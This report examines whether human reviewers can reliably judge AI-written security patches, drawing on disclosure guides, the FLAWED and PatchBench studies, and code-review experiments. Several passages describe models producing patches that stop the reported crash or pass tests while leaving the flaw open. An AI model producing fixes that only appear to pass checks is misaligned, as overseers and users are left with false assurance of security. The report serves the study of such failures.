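# Whether human review of AI security fixes can keep pace with rising model capability

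## What a reviewer of a security fix has to decide

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to read private data, crash the program or take control of the machine it runs on. A security fix, or patch, is a code change meant to remove the flaw. People, helped by automated testing tools, used to find nearly all such flaws, write the fixes and check one another's changes. Large language models now find a large share of the flaws and write many of the candidate fixes, but people still decide which fixes go into the software.

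That decision can remain a real check only if qualified people have enough hours to make it and can tell a correct fix from one that only looks correct, even when they could not have written the fix themselves. Either condition can fail without the other, since a project may have plenty of willing reviewers who approve wrong fixes, or one excellent reviewer with more fixes than she can ever review.

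There are already reports of a shortage of human time. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on a search for flaws in widely used software, identified the bottleneck as the "human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". Some maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes into a software project, had asked Anthropic to send them vulnerability reports more slowly. This evidence is mostly about confirming reports and writing fixes, and it doesn't show how well people judge the fixes.

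### From candidate finding to installed fix

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A finder discovers the flaw, a reporter tells the vendor, the vendor prepares a patch, and a deployer installs it. Sometimes a coordinator acts as an intermediary. In open-source software, the maintainers, many of them volunteers, do the vendor's job.

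AI has changed the discovery stage most. A model reads source code or runs the program and produces a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. It may also produce a proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers the flaw. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had logged 37,966 candidates in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 reported vulnerabilities.

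The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a reported vulnerability is real, how serious it is and who should act on it. Anthropic passes findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each issue, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It sends other findings to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. Google has automated more of this work for its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), triaging a report used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more and relied mostly on human judgment. Software now filters out spam and duplicates, runs the proof of concept on the affected versions, proposes a severity and routes the bug to a human owner, who can change the rating.

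AI also writes fixes. For most Chrome vulnerabilities, Google runs an agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps) that proposes several candidate fixes. A second agent criticises them in a loop with the first, and further agents write tests before a developer looks at the result. In open source, an outsider may submit a fix along with the vulnerability report. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme that pairs AI-assisted research with human experts, the security firm Trail of Bits gives selected projects an engineer for a week to triage bugs and to write and submit fixes. Under its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to provide a candidate patch when its tools produce one, label the patch's origin, and offer to work with the maintainer on a production-quality version.

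In fix review, someone decides whether to accept the proposed change. This can happen twice. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its patching agent CodeMender, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to an open-source project. The project's maintainers, the only people who could merge the patch, still had to decide for themselves whether to accept it.

An accepted fix protects users only after the vendor releases an update and they install it. Anthropic cautions that fixes for the vulnerabilities it counts as patched may not be widely installed. If the fix is public before then, attackers can study the changed lines, work out what was wrong and attack machines that still run the old version. Google calls this period the patch gap. It makes a reviewer's mistake more harmful, because a partial fix can show attackers where to look while the flaw stays open.

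It also creates pressure to hurry. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release for Chrome take one to two days altogether. For critical and high-severity flaws that it reports from January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days. Its earlier policy set a 90-day deadline. But CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* says a well-tested patch that arrives later is better than a premature one that causes further problems.

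### Why triage is the easier judgment to confirm

Many of the same people triage reports and review fixes, so bogus reports take maintainers' time away from reading patches. A working proof of concept can settle the main question in triage, which is whether the flaw exists, because one input that triggers the flaw is enough to show it. Judging how serious the flaw is may take longer. One input can't settle fix review, because the reviewer has to be satisfied that *no* input still reaches the flaw, and a passing test rules out only the inputs it covers.

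For this reason, a good record in triage is weak evidence of good fixes. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, which is good evidence that the models find real bugs but no evidence about whether they repair them. The number of patched vulnerabilities also needs careful reading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "patched upstream" as a patch having landed after the report went out, so a patch that fixes only half the problem would still count.

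### Four things to establish, and a small example

To accept a fix with good reason, a reviewer must establish that:

1. the change removes the root cause, the flaw in the code that makes the attack possible;
2. it closes every route by which an attacker could reach that flaw;
3. the program still does what its users and developers intend;
4. the change adds no new flaw.

In a constructed C example, a function copies `n` bytes into a 256-byte buffer, and two other functions call it.

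```c
int store_field(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[256];
    memcpy(buf, src, n);        /* nothing checks that n fits */
    return process(buf, n);
}

int read_header(const char *p, size_t n)  { return store_field(p, n); }
int read_comment(const char *p, size_t n) { return store_field(p, n); }
```

The proof of concept sends a 300-byte header through `read_header`, and the copy writes 44 bytes past the end of the buffer. Two engineers each propose adding the line `if (n > 256) return -1;`. Fix A adds it to `read_header`, and Fix B adds it to `store_field`, before the copy.

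Both fixes stop the proof of concept, and both pass the project's tests if those use only short fields. But an attacker who sends 300 bytes through `read_comment` still overflows the buffer under fix A, while fix B rejects the input from any caller. A reviewer can't see this from the text of fix A alone, because the change is correct for the caller it covers and doesn't mention `read_comment`. The reviewer has to look for a second caller in code that the fix doesn't change.

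A reviewer of Fix B has to check whether the file format allows headers of 300 bytes. If it does, the program now refuses valid files, and the right repair is a bigger buffer. If Fix B had instead accepted long headers by copying only the first 256 bytes, while still passing the original `n` to `process`, that function would read 44 bytes beyond the buffer for a 300-byte header. This would remove the overflow but might let an attacker obtain the contents of neighbouring memory.

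Reviewers can also disagree about the root cause. If a project's convention is that callers check lengths, putting the same check in both callers would be a defensible fix, though anyone who later adds a third caller without the check could reopen the vulnerability.

### The same mistakes in real software

The two-caller problem has a close counterpart in Windows. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, examined 24 zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers were using before a fix existed. One was in a Windows printing component, where an attacker could control a memory copy by sending a message of type 0x6D. An exploit from the year before had used the same copy through message type 0x75. Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced the raw memory addresses in the message with offsets, which changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but did not fix the root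 cause. Microsoft did not ship a patch that checks that every such copy stays inside the message's buffer until January 2021.

Stone, who worked at Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, calls a patch complete only if it is both *correct* and *comprehensive*. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere it is needed. She says vendors often blocked only the path used in the proof of concept.

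AI agents make this mistake as well. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler is supposed to pack long argument lists into an array, but because of a wrong constant it failed to do so in one case. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program expected an array, found something else and read memory it should not have. An agent stopped the reported crash by adding a check where it occurred, in one of several routines that read arguments. A similar operation on arrays still triggered the bad read. Worse, when the first argument happened to be a real array, the new check let it through and the program silently computed its answer from the wrong arguments. The developers fixed the flaw by correcting the compiler.

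Reviewers can easily underrate the requirement to preserve behaviour, because a fix that breaks legitimate uses can still pass every security test. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that rejecting all input removes a vulnerability but also removes the program's function. Existing tests may miss the damage if they never exercise the code that the patch changed. *EviRepair* (2026), which describes an AI repair system, therefore writes its acceptance criteria as a table of cases in which the attack and its variants must fail and legitimate inputs must behave as before. Such a table doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to include.

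A security fix can introduce a new flaw even when its author is careful. In 2019, Chrome's first patch for a bug in its JavaScript engine missed some of the ways to trigger it. The second patch was deliberately more conservative, but Stone reports that it introduced another vulnerability.

Stone's cases don't show how common such failures are among patches in general, because they include only flaws that attackers chose to exploit. Within that group, the share is large. Six of the 24 zero-days from 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already public, and Stone (2022) judged that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of those seen in the first six months of 2022. Most of these failures happened at companies with professional security teams, before language models wrote many patches, so human review of human fixes is an imperfect standard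 for judging human review of AI fixes.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts AI-written fixes into categories close to the four requirements. A patch may fix the vulnerability cleanly, fix it but wrongly change behaviour, fail to fix it, fix it but add a new one, or fail and add a new one. Only 26% of the patches in that test, which used six deliberately difficult vulnerabilities, were clean. Deciding whether a patch is clean also takes judgment. One vulnerability let user input reach an unsafe component that evaluates expressions. Models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but the better repair is to replace the component with a restricted evaluator. 1Password counted some patches of this general sort as fixes but flagged them as fragile, because another input might still reach the unsafe component.

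### What a reviewer needs to know

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert reviewer assesses a patch. She reconstructs the root cause from the crash report and the behaviour of the proof of concept, then judges whether the patch fixes that defect or only adds a check where the program crashed. The paper describes this judgment as usually reliable but slow. It draws on at least three kinds of competence, and a reviewer may have one without the others.

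Security knowledge covers how code goes wrong under attack. A reviewer of `store_field` needs it to recognize that both an unchecked copy and a shortened copy with the old length are dangerous. Knowledge of the codebase covers what the program is for and how its parts depend on each other. Here, that includes knowing that `read_comment` exists, whether 300-byte headers are legal, and which code is supposed to check lengths. Reviewing experience is skill at judging someone else's change, including the habit of asking what it leaves out.

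The outside firms in Anthropic's programme can confirm that a bug is real, but Anthropic learns only from the maintainers whether they intend to fix it, because a real bug may fall outside the threats that a project means to defend against. This limits triage, and it would matter at least as much in fix review. For its own triage, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* checked scanner warnings by hand, often on code fragments without the surrounding project. The work took security knowledge and careful reading, and the missing context made it harder. This manual checking became the main bottleneck of the study.

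Reviewers need more than knowledge of the code. CERT/CC advises that isolating a vulnerability often takes developers who know the code, and that they should look for routes to the vulnerability other than the one in the report. But Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, note that developers deeply familiar with a codebase frequently write fixes that treat the symptom rather than the cause. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, since it concerns people writing fixes, but a developer who stops at the symptom in her own patch may well accept a patch from someone else that does the same.

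Two people can pool what they know, as when a security engineer prepares a patch and a maintainer reviews it, but this takes hours of both people's time. In comments that 1Password published with its results, Anthropic recommended keeping "domain experts" as final reviewers at current model capabilities. The term could mean a security researcher new to the project or a maintainer who has never studied an exploit. The number of qualified reviewers depends a good deal on whether either of them counts.

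## How good AI-written security fixes are, and how they fail

The workload of those final reviewers depends on how many of the fixes they receive are wrong, and for routine flaws fairly few are. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) describes a test in which models had to correct insecure code. The strongest model succeeded 90% of the time, and the models did best on flaws with one standard remedy. For example, if a program builds a database query by pasting in what the user typed, the remedy is a parameterized query, which keeps the user's text separate from the commands. A script scored the answers by checking that the insecure pattern was gone and the secure one was present, so the test could include only flaws whose remedy its designers could specify in advance. Results are much worse for flaws that need changes in several parts of a program.

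### The FLAWED study

The most detailed test of such flaws is the 1Password study mentioned earlier, by the password-manager company's research team, Off-by-1 Labs. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) reports how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patched six vulnerabilities in open-source software. The acronym stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the AI framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool, and they averaged 9.1 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. The team picked vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. It included only those whose official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

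Each model worked in three settings: it wrote a patch in one go, revised the patch with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. For each vulnerability, the team wrote nine prompts that imitated different kinds of developer and gave information ranging from correct to wrong. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of setting and prompt, which produced 540 patches per vulnerability and 6,480 across all models and vulnerabilities. The team excluded 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the existing fix.

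Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 1Password counted 26.0% as clean fixes. Another 20.1% fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. Leaving the original vulnerability open was by far the most common failure. Typically, the model blocked the route that the proof of concept used but missed another route to the same flaw.

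Even among the patches that closed the hole, 1Password judged more than a third fragile because they left the dangerous operation in place behind a new barrier. The unsafe expression evaluator described earlier, in Spring AI, let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Escaping a list of characters in the user's text blocks the proof-of-concept string, but it stops other attacks only if the list covers every character an attacker could use. A restricted evaluator doesn't depend on such a list, because it won't run code whatever the text contains.

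1Password's 17% figure for fixes that were both clean and robust has been reported as a share of two different totals. According to *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026), Hoodlet said that about 17% of the clean patches ("Scenario 1") addressed the root cause. 1Password's research page gives 17% as a share of all the AI-generated patches, which fits the rest of the data. Underhill reports that 37.5% of successful fixes were fragile, and removing those from the 26.0% of patches that were clean leaves about 16% of all patches. Hoodlet's wording would leave only about 4%, and would mean that more than four in five clean fixes were fragile.

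The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when models had vetted, correct guidance about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. Underhill reports success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance, which seem to count every patch that closed the hole, whether or not it changed behaviour. The two 15% figures are hard to reconcile. Either nearly every successful fix written under wrong guidance was clean, or 1Password's post mixes the two measures and the real drop in clean fixes was steeper. Models often followed wrong instructions even when their own test runs contradicted them. Richer prompts raised the success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to stop models adding new flaws.

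The guidance result also suggests that mistakes in triage can carry through to fix review. A bug report often includes a guess at the cause, and if the person doing triage passes on a wrong guess, the model is likely to base its patch on it. A reviewer who then checks the patch against the same report may miss the mistake, because the two agree.

Generating patches was cheap. One attempt, including automated validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If both models produced clean fixes at the overall rate of about one in four, a clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11 in attempts. But someone still has to identify the clean fixes, and 1Password's figures exclude the cost of confirming that a patch fully fixes the vulnerability and preserves the program's behaviour.

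### How far to trust the 26%

The same two models graded the patches, each grading its own in a fresh session and then the other's, and the reported rates average the two sets of grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an angry post by Davi Ottenheimer on the blog flyingpenguin, uses the paper's own later sections to show that the automated grades matched the human reviewers' grades only 65.9% of the time.

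In the Linux case, the graders took the kernel maintainers' official fix as the right answer, but that fix contained an off-by-one error (a count or boundary wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected in the next commit. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. The paper reports that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability, but adding the 224 missed cases would raise that to about 8%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw into a callback, a function that the program runs later, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

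Ottenheimer accuses 1Password of publishing false figures for commercial gain, but his corrections mostly make the models look worse than the headline did. They suggest that the true clean rate for Linux and Chrome was lower than reported. For the other four programs, nobody has shown whether the grading errors raised or lowered the reported rate.

1Password now acknowledges feedback that its default tool settings and spending cap may have held the models back. In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues' test of AI agents on C and C++ flaws, raising the $5 limit per task by up to five times barely increased the number of correct patches, so money alone was probably not the constraint. The choice of tools mattered more. Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and 47.9% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Neither comparison measured how better verification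 would have affected 1Password's six cases.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises FLAWED’s scholarship. FLAWED claims there is very little prior work, although Meta had already published a closely related benchmark, and it uses "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. Hussain also points to a rebuttal by Trail of Bits. Both sides have something at stake, because Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, FLAWED faults two of that programme’s patches, and the people who wrote FLAWED had worked at Trail of Bits.

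1Password updated its work on 26 October 2026, without Hoodlet. The revised post gives the same three headline shares as the August press coverage. Its title now specifies "complex, novel vulnerabilities"; Ottenheimer had complained that the earlier title lacked this qualification. The revised post also says the team expected a success rate *above* 67%, which makes the results appear to refute the prediction. But in the September copy of the paper, the team expected failures or new flaws in *more than* 30% of cases, and the results confirmed this even more strongly than expected.

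The biggest limit on the 26% is the choice of cases. The team made thousands of attempts but at only six vulnerabilities, all chosen because they were hard to fix, and clean-fix rates varied a lot between them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet says he wanted flaws urgent enough for defenders to use a model. The result is therefore relevant to emergencies, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary security fixes.

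The study also doesn't show that people would have done better, since it has no human comparison group. Ottenheimer found two cases in the paper where a human fix could be checked. One was the kernel maintainers' off-by-one error. In the other, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but other human patches have also been flawed. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, describes one (CVE-2018-7191) where developers added a check on device names and created a new vulnerability that a later patch had to remove.

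### Fixes in real projects

Evidence from the field is thinner. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests (proposed changes that await a maintainer's decision) to open-source projects by 22 June, of which maintainers had merged 37. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of the fixes. The merged changes also included new tests, security scanning and features, and the firm's engineers vouched for the work, so these were not raw model patches. An unmerged request was not necessarily bad, since many were still in progress. The main limitation is that a merge shows only that a maintainer accepted the change, and it is uncertain whether maintainers accept only correct fixes.

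*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of whether AI-written changes add new flaws. It took more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports paired with the developers' own fixes, and compared the developers' patches with patches from the model Llama 3.3 and from several agents. Most of these issues are ordinary bugs, so the study addresses only one of a reviewer's four questions, whether the change introduces a vulnerability. Sajadi and colleagues concluded that the security of a patch depended heavily on context, and they recommended predicting the risk from both the wording of the issue and the code involved. If such predictions worked, a project could send its riskiest patches to its best reviewers. However, Llama 3.3 is weak by current standards, so we can infer little from the study about how often today's models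 add flaws.

### Whether the error rate is falling

Success rates have risen since the first attempts. Meta (2025) reports that Google's early work on AI patching fixed 15% of a set of crashes found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. This figure isn't directly comparable with later ones from other studies, because the bugs and the standard of success differ. Even small changes to a test can affect the results considerably. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found that telling an agent how to build and test the software raised its success rate at stopping the crash by about 20 percentage points on C and C++ bugs, using the same model.

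Comparisons between older and newer models are useful when both are tested on the same bugs with the same tools. PatchBench has such comparisons for three model families. Shen and colleagues gave each model 213 tasks, then checked its patches on further inputs that triggered the flaw and on harmless inputs that the program should still handle correctly. The first two columns of figures in the table are their results for models running in OpenHands, and the last two are calculated from those results.

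| Model | Stops the reported crash | Passes all checks | Wrong, out of patches that stop the crash | Stop the crash, out of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 45% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% | 60% |

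The later model does better in every family. The GPT pair gives the clearest comparison because the models in the other two pairs differ in size as well as generation. Sonnet is smaller than Opus, and Flash is smaller than Pro. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks solved rose by 16 percentage points. If a reviewer discards every patch that fails the proof of concept, 56% of the remaining GPT-5 patches are wrong, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

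That is a real improvement, but two in five patches are still wrong, and someone has to catch them. The tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the chain of function calls shown in the crash report. On 67 of the 213 tasks, all eleven agents they tried failed.

Newer models may score higher simply because they have seen more of the published fixes. On an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches were close copies of the developers' own. For PatchBench, they moved each flaw into a more recent version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. A model can't pass this benchmark by reciting the old patch, so the gains are more likely to reflect skill.

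Le and colleagues report less encouraging results. They tested three generations of Claude models on 112 real bugs, checking the models' fixes against the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), the newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. Le and colleagues describe the improvement on the maintainers' tests as marginal.

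Part of the disagreement with PatchBench probably arises because a maintainer's test may require one particular design, so a secure patch can fail it. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), an independent experiment with five models, found that five of its security tests were rejecting valid alternative fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. Still, a model that can't work out what the maintainers want will create work for them even if its patch is secure, because somebody has to explain the problem or rewrite the patch.

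*CWE-bench* (2026) has the one useful result for models released since August 2026. It tests agents on 250 tasks that require them to find the vulnerabilities in a codebase and then repair them. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% of the tasks at the first try, and on 79% at least once in four tries. The next three agents were within three points of it on first tries. These results can't be used to extend the PatchBench trend, because the tasks are different and include finding the flaw. A project benefits from the extra tries only if it can tell which of the four worked. A third of Opus 5.5's first attempts still failed, although it is a generation later than the model in FLAWED.

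AI-written new code has improved similarly. CyberScoop reports that the security company Veracode found an average security pass rate of around 56% for AI-generated code, with newer models such as GPT-5.5 closer to 70%. Writing secure new code differs from repairing old code, so this is at best indirect evidence that fixes are improving too.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

Many bad patches never need human review. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 AI patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. Only 24.8% were fully correct, but 51.4% failed both the security test and the ordinary functional tests, so a project that runs those tests would reject them automatically. The fixes that matter for reviewers are the plausible but wrong ones that pass the obvious checks.

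In all three model families in PatchBench, wrong patches that stop the reported crash make up a larger share of the newer model's errors. The share rose from 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 77% to 87% for the Claude models. The GPT family had little room to rise, since GPT-5 was already at 93%. For Gemini, these patches also rose as a share of all attempts, from 26% to 34%. The newer Gemini model solved more tasks, but in many cases where the older model's patch had visibly failed, the newer model's patch was wrong but stopped the crash.

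This measures how often one simple check catches the errors. It is reasonable to infer that people also find the remaining errors harder to spot, but none of these comparisons had human reviewers examine patches from both generations. However, the errors follow patterns that a reviewer can learn. Of the patches that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol on the older benchmark, 81% changed a function named in the crash report. The figure was still 64% where the developers had made their fix elsewhere. A reviewer who knows this can treat a new check at the crash site as a warning and look for the cause further back.

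Trying a different exploit against a patch can also show that the fix is incomplete. *P2Patch* (2026), which describes a repair system that attacks its own patches, reports that 41% of the system's runs produced a patch that blocked the first exploit but later failed against another exploit for the same vulnerability. Testing only the first exploit would have missed these errors.

The off-by-one error in the Linux kernel suggests that some mistakes are hard for both people and AI to catch. The maintainers missed it when they put it into the kernel, then corrected it one commit later. The AI graders missed it in about nine cases out of ten, which is understandable because they were comparing each patch with an official fix that contained the same error. A reviewer who relies on a trusted reference can be misled in the same way.

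## What studies of reviewers imply as fixes get harder to judge

The AI graders missed the kernel error partly because they relied on a faulty reference. Nobody knows whether people would have done better, because hardly anyone has measured how often human reviewers catch a wrong security fix. In the best experiments on a related task, developers review new code that contains a vulnerability, and researchers count how many notice it. This is close to one of the four questions a fix reviewer has to answer, whether the change adds a new flaw, but it is neither triage nor fix review.

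### What developers notice in new code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The reviewers did not know that the study was about security. Eighty of them got code with an SQL injection, the flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database query. The other 66 got code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Checking the input fixes both flaws, and the reviewers could see everything they needed on the screen.

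The SQL injection is a textbook flaw, and 65% of the reviewers given code with it found it. Only 21% of those given the unchecked number found it. (The paper's text gives 18%, but its count is 14 of 66.) Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found their flaw, but 60 never did, 45 of whom had been given the unchecked number.

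Some reviewers may miss vulnerabilities because they are looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 people and 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one had no checklist, one had a general checklist of 22 items, and one had a checklist of seven items tailored to this code change.

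| Flaw | What reviewers knew | Found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | Nothing about security | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| SQL injection (2021) | After a warning, both looks combined | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | Nothing about security | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | After a warning, both looks combined | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in log (2022) | Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) |
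| Password in log (2022) | Asked to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | Nothing about security | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| MD5 (2022) | Asked to look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A one-line request made a very large difference, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. The rows with a warning or a request are the better guide to fix review, because someone reviewing a security fix already knows that security is at stake. But the reviewer will be focused on the reported flaw, and may be no more likely to notice a new one elsewhere in the patch than reviewers were to notice the password in the log. The code in the 2021 experiment also contained an ordinary bug, planted to check that people were making an effort. Eight reviewers who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who finds one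 real fault in a patch may likewise stop looking.

These experiments mainly measured one of the three kinds of competence described earlier, security knowledge, along with the readiness to use it. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better in 2021, but that link did not reappear in 2022, and years of professional experience made no significant difference in either. People were more likely to find the password in the log if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they were interrupted. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a shortage of reviewing hours could also lower the detection rate.

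Neither experiment measured knowledge of the codebase. The researchers wrote the code so that no participant would already know it. A maintainer has an advantage over these participants because she knows her project, but her job is also harder, since the evidence against a fix may lie outside the changed lines, as the second caller of `store_field` did.

In a 2013 experiment that both Braz papers cite, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small but complete web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to object. In fix review, that willingness would also mean rejecting more correct fixes. Braz and colleagues report that the researchers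 concluded manual review may be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

### People judging machine-written fixes

Studies of people handling AI-written patches are more recent, and few measure detection. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, come closest among studies that use language models. They plan an experiment with 60 freelance developers and have run a pilot with eight PhD students. Each student repaired four vulnerable Python files, two by hand and two with an AI assistant, and could run visible tests at any time. After submission, hidden tests checked for other ways to exploit the same flaw. A patch that passed the visible functional tests but failed a security test counted as a "fake fix", much the same as a plausible but wrong fix.

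Biolo and colleagues expected students to produce more fake fixes with AI help, but the students produced two by hand and none with the assistant, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. With the assistant, 50% of submissions passed the security tests, compared with 44% by hand. Some students were unsure whether their patches were correct. The assistant was gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The students were repairing code and could accept the model's suggestions, so the pilot doesn't separate skill at judging a patch from skill at producing one.

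Other studies have people judge patches under easier conditions than a maintainer faces. In *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), a paper on an AI repair system, four people with at least two years' experience of software security and C or C++ rated the system's patches from 1 to 5 by how closely each matched the behaviour of the known correct fix. A maintainer has no such fix to compare against. An incomplete patch could also score 3 and count as a workable draft, which is reasonable for a drafting tool but too lenient for deciding whether to merge.

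Acceptance rates have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how many of the accepted or rejected changes were wrong. In the two field trials described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), engineers applied 19% and 21% of the AI-written changes they saw. These changes responded to ordinary review comments and, as far as the trials show, were mostly unrelated to security. A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a sign of caution, since the rejected changes may have been correct.

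An experiment by Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) has the right design for measuring how well reviewers detect flawed patches. According to its published plan, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), reviewers classify security patches from automated repair tools as correct, partially correct or wrong. The hypothesis is that reviewers will accept partially correct patches as correct. The experiment also tests whether reviewers change their decisions after learning that a patch came from a specialised security tool. If they do, the labels of origin that Anthropic promises to attach to its patches could influence reviewers as well as inform them. The experiment took place in an academic setting with a few popular repair tools and common types of vulnerability, so even excellent detection would not show how well reviewers judge fixes for the multi-file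 flaws in the 1Password study.

### Where the detection rate could go

No flaw in the Braz experiments was too hard for all the participants. Two professional security engineers who tried out the 2022 material found both of its flaws. The results therefore show how reviewers differ when the difficulty stays the same. No experiment has tested what matters for AI fixes, which is how the same reviewers do as the difficulty rises, eventually beyond the ability of nearly all of them. The detection rate might decline steadily, drop suddenly or barely change.

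We would expect a **steady decline** if reviewers vary a lot in what they know, because each increase in difficulty would defeat a few more of them. The difference between 65% for the SQL injection and 21% for the unchecked number fits this, although two flaws are too few to show the shape of a curve. Longer patches would also contribute to a steady decline, because a reviewer with a fixed amount of time can give less of it to each line. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, are consistently longer than the developers' own, even though the agents' success rates are high. They argue that this makes the patches harder to verify.

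A sudden drop is more plausible for a single reviewer, who may lack the one fact the decision depends on. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is broken won't learn it by rereading the code. Among people who looked for security problems but missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. Two maintainers who learned their trade on the same code and have the same gaps may catch one kind of error nearly every time but never catch the next kind, even while the average over all developers falls slowly. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If two reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, at least one will catch it 64% of the time, but if neither knows the relevant fact, the second reviewer doesn't improve the odds.

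The detection rate might change little if checking a fix takes much less skill than writing one. To reject a fix, a reviewer needs only one input that defeats it, however sophisticated the rest of the patch is. If stronger models keep adding checks at the crash site instead of correcting the cause, reviewers who know this pattern could also keep catching the error, even if they couldn't write a better patch themselves.

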